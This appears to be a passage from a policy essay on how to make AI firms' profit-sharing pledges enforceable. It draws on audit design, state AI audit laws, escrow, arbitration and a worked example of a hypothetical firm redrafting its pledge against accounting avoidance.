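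An AI firm's pledge could copy much of the Gujarat study's audit design. The distributor could pick an accountant at random from a list and pay them a fixed fee from money the firm deposited when it signed. A second accountant could repeat part of the work without warning. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, whereas four accounting networks audit most of the world's largest companies. One of them will already be the AI firm's auditor, and the others may want its consulting work.

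An accuracy bonus would also be harder to design, because two honest accountants can disagree about how long a chip will last, while two engineers who test the same chimney ten days apart should get similar results. Repeat checks would work best on matters of fact, such as the date of a sale or the owner of a supplier.

### New audits of AI firms

Since 2025, lawmakers and researchers have paid much more attention to auditing AI firms, but mainly to check safety promises rather than financial ones. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary of the findings.

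The developer still hires the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the largest fine is $3 million, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

California and Virginia have focused on the auditors. California will set standards and keep a public register, and only auditors on the register may offer AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, reports the criticism that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist. A profit pledge has an advantage here because there are already plenty of accountants.

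Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier AI Auditing* how independent audits of AI developers might work. They say an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but they doubt this is enough, since the auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. They suggest that insurers, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. They do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well each would work.

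*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that, apart from financial pressure, an outside auditor may stay quiet to keep its access to a laboratory's data and models. A pledge should therefore give the accountant a right of access that the firm cannot withdraw. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A pledge could likewise let the accountant assume that any missing document would have increased the payment.

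The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's independence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' promises of outside review, giving Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% and Google DeepMind 10%. But Anthropic had limited its reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An accountant with the same limit could confirm that a committee had approved the price of a licence, but not assess whether the price was too low.

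### Giving someone the power to enforce

An accurate report achieves little unless somebody can act on it. The pledge should name its beneficiaries and give each of them the right to see the report and sue. Since 1999, English law has allowed a contract to give the right to sue to beneficiaries that did not sign it. With three or four independent beneficiaries, the firm could not end a dispute by winning over one of them. Their claims might overlap, so the contract should make them share one accountant and one set of proceedings.

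Patent licences offer a useful model for audit rights. The patent owner can usually send an accountant to inspect the licensee's books, and the licensee pays the accountant's bill if it has underpaid by more than about 5%. The bill would be trivial for an AI firm, so interest on the unpaid amount matters more. At 10% a year, a firm that underpaid by $1 billion would owe about $1.6 billion after five years and would gain little by stalling.

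The contract can also list acts that count as a breach whatever the reason, such as granting an exclusive licence without 60 days' notice. The beneficiaries then wouldn't have to prove a motive, which the sellers in the Qinetiq case could not do. Sometimes an innocent firm would be in breach because its lawyers forgot to send the notice.

Arbitration lets the parties choose judges who understand accounting, and more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign awards. Arbitration is usually private, though, so the public might never learn that the firm underpaid. The contract should require the arbitrators to publish their decision.

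O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the firm pay the distributor's legal fees. This would work better if the firm deposited the money at signing, because a distributor that can recover its costs only after winning still has to find the money to sue.

An escrow account, which a neutral agent controls, prevents the firm from using disputed money until the case ends. Buyers of companies often leave part of the price in escrow for a year or so. If Aspen had to deposit the full $4 billion before it could argue that it owed less, it would want a quick decision. But an exaggerated claim could tie up money that an honest firm needs.

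A distributor could get stronger protection by taking security over the shares of the subsidiary that owns Aspen's models. Banks that finance a power station usually take security over the shares of the company that owns it, so that they can seize the station if the borrower defaults. The distributor would rank ahead of Aspen's ordinary creditors, but other lenders would charge Aspen more because that asset would no longer be available to them. The security would also lose its value if the subsidiary licensed away its best model cheaply, so the contract would have to restrict licences too.

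### Redrafting a one-sentence pledge

Suppose Aspen begins with the promise "Aspen will give 10% of its profits to the public." The group earns $40 billion in its third year, so it should give $4 billion. But if "Aspen" means only the parent company, the parent can pay a subsidiary $40 billion to use the group's models and owe the public nothing.

The table adds one term at a time. The third column gives a move that would still work, and the fourth shows what Aspen would pay for the third year if it made that move.

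| Added wording | What it stops | What still works | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Profits means the group's audited consolidated profit before tax, with the adjustments listed below." | Picking net profit; fees between group companies | Spinning off the company that owns the models, which earns $30 billion | $1 billion |
| "The group includes any company that it spins off or that the same owners control." | Spin-offs and sister companies | Licensing the models to an outsider for $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
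| "Related parties pay market prices, and any buyer or exclusive licensee of a model must sign this pledge." | Moving the profit to a firm that never signed | Spending $40 billion on research | Nothing |
| "Aspen pays 10% of its total profit since signing, less earlier payments, and at least 1% of each year's revenue." | Paying nothing; moving profit between years | The same spending | $0.8 billion |
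| "In 2041 Aspen will hand over shares worth 10% of the rise in its market value since signing, less earlier payments." | Reinvesting for ever | Holding down the share price in 2041 | $0.8 billion, and shares in 2041 |

The last term combines a profit pledge with a share pledge. If the research is worth the $40 billion it cost, Aspen's market value should be higher by about that amount. Aspen would have paid $1.5 billion over its first three years, so it would hand over another $2.5 billion in shares, bringing the total to $4 billion. If the research fails, the public gets no more than the minimum, but Aspen's shareholders have lost far more. The public would still have to wait until 2041, and the measured rise might be too small because investors had already expected part of it when Aspen signed. An average share price would be safer than a single day's, as with OpenAI's warrant.

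Aspen's pledge would also need an enforcement clause: "An independent distributor may inspect Aspen's records and choose the accountant, Aspen will place disputed sums in escrow, and no change to this pledge takes effect without the distributor's consent." This would stop Aspen from hiding its ledgers, profiting from a long dispute or weakening the pledge later.

These terms would not prevent everything that could reduce the payment. Aspen could pay its staff, including those who own many of its shares, far more than they would earn elsewhere. A market-price rule could cover the founders' pay, but nobody knows the market price of a researcher whom every laboratory wants to hire. Those researchers could also leave and start a company not bound by the pledge, and California, where many AI firms are based, bars most agreements that would stop them. Aspen's managers could also spend badly on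 projects they sincerely believed in, which would reduce the payment as much as deliberate avoidance would.

### Would any firm sign?

Signing is voluntary, so stricter terms can raise less money if they deter firms from signing. Suppose a firm has a 60% chance of signing a loose pledge, under which it would end up paying a quarter of the full amount. It has only a 20% chance of signing a strict pledge, but would then pay 90%. The public can expect 15% of the full amount from the loose pledge and 18% from the strict one. If the chance of signing the strict pledge were 15%, the public could expect only 13.5% from it, and the loose pledge would raise more.

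Honest firms have good reasons to hesitate over strict terms, which would require them to pay for extra accountants, reveal plans to outsiders and ask permission for ordinary deals. Borrowers accept similar restrictions because they receive a loan in return, whereas a firm that signs a pledge receives mostly goodwill.

One reply is that a firm that intends to pay loses little by accepting many of these terms, such as defining profit, covering its subsidiaries and giving up the right to change the pledge on its own. The contract could require the most expensive safeguards (escrow, a randomly chosen accountant and repeat checks) only once the firm's annual profit passed, say, $50 billion. The clause that O'Keefe and colleagues propose likewise requires large payments only after a windfall.

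Firms may also accept scrutiny if their rivals face it too. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This is weak evidence about profit pledges because the law's fines are tiny and it also applies to OpenAI's competitors. But it suggests that several firms might sign a strict pledge together even if none would sign alone.

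A pledge can be flexible without being weaker. An independent distributor could switch between grants and direct payments as freely as the fund that Anthropic owns, but the firm would still have to hand over the money.

The duty on buyers and licensees to honor the pledge is the hardest term to get firms to accept. It must apply before profits are large, because the easiest way for a firm to escape would be to sell its technology before anyone knew what it was worth. But a young firm that needs money for computers may have little else to sell, and every buyer would offer less for a model that came with the pledge.
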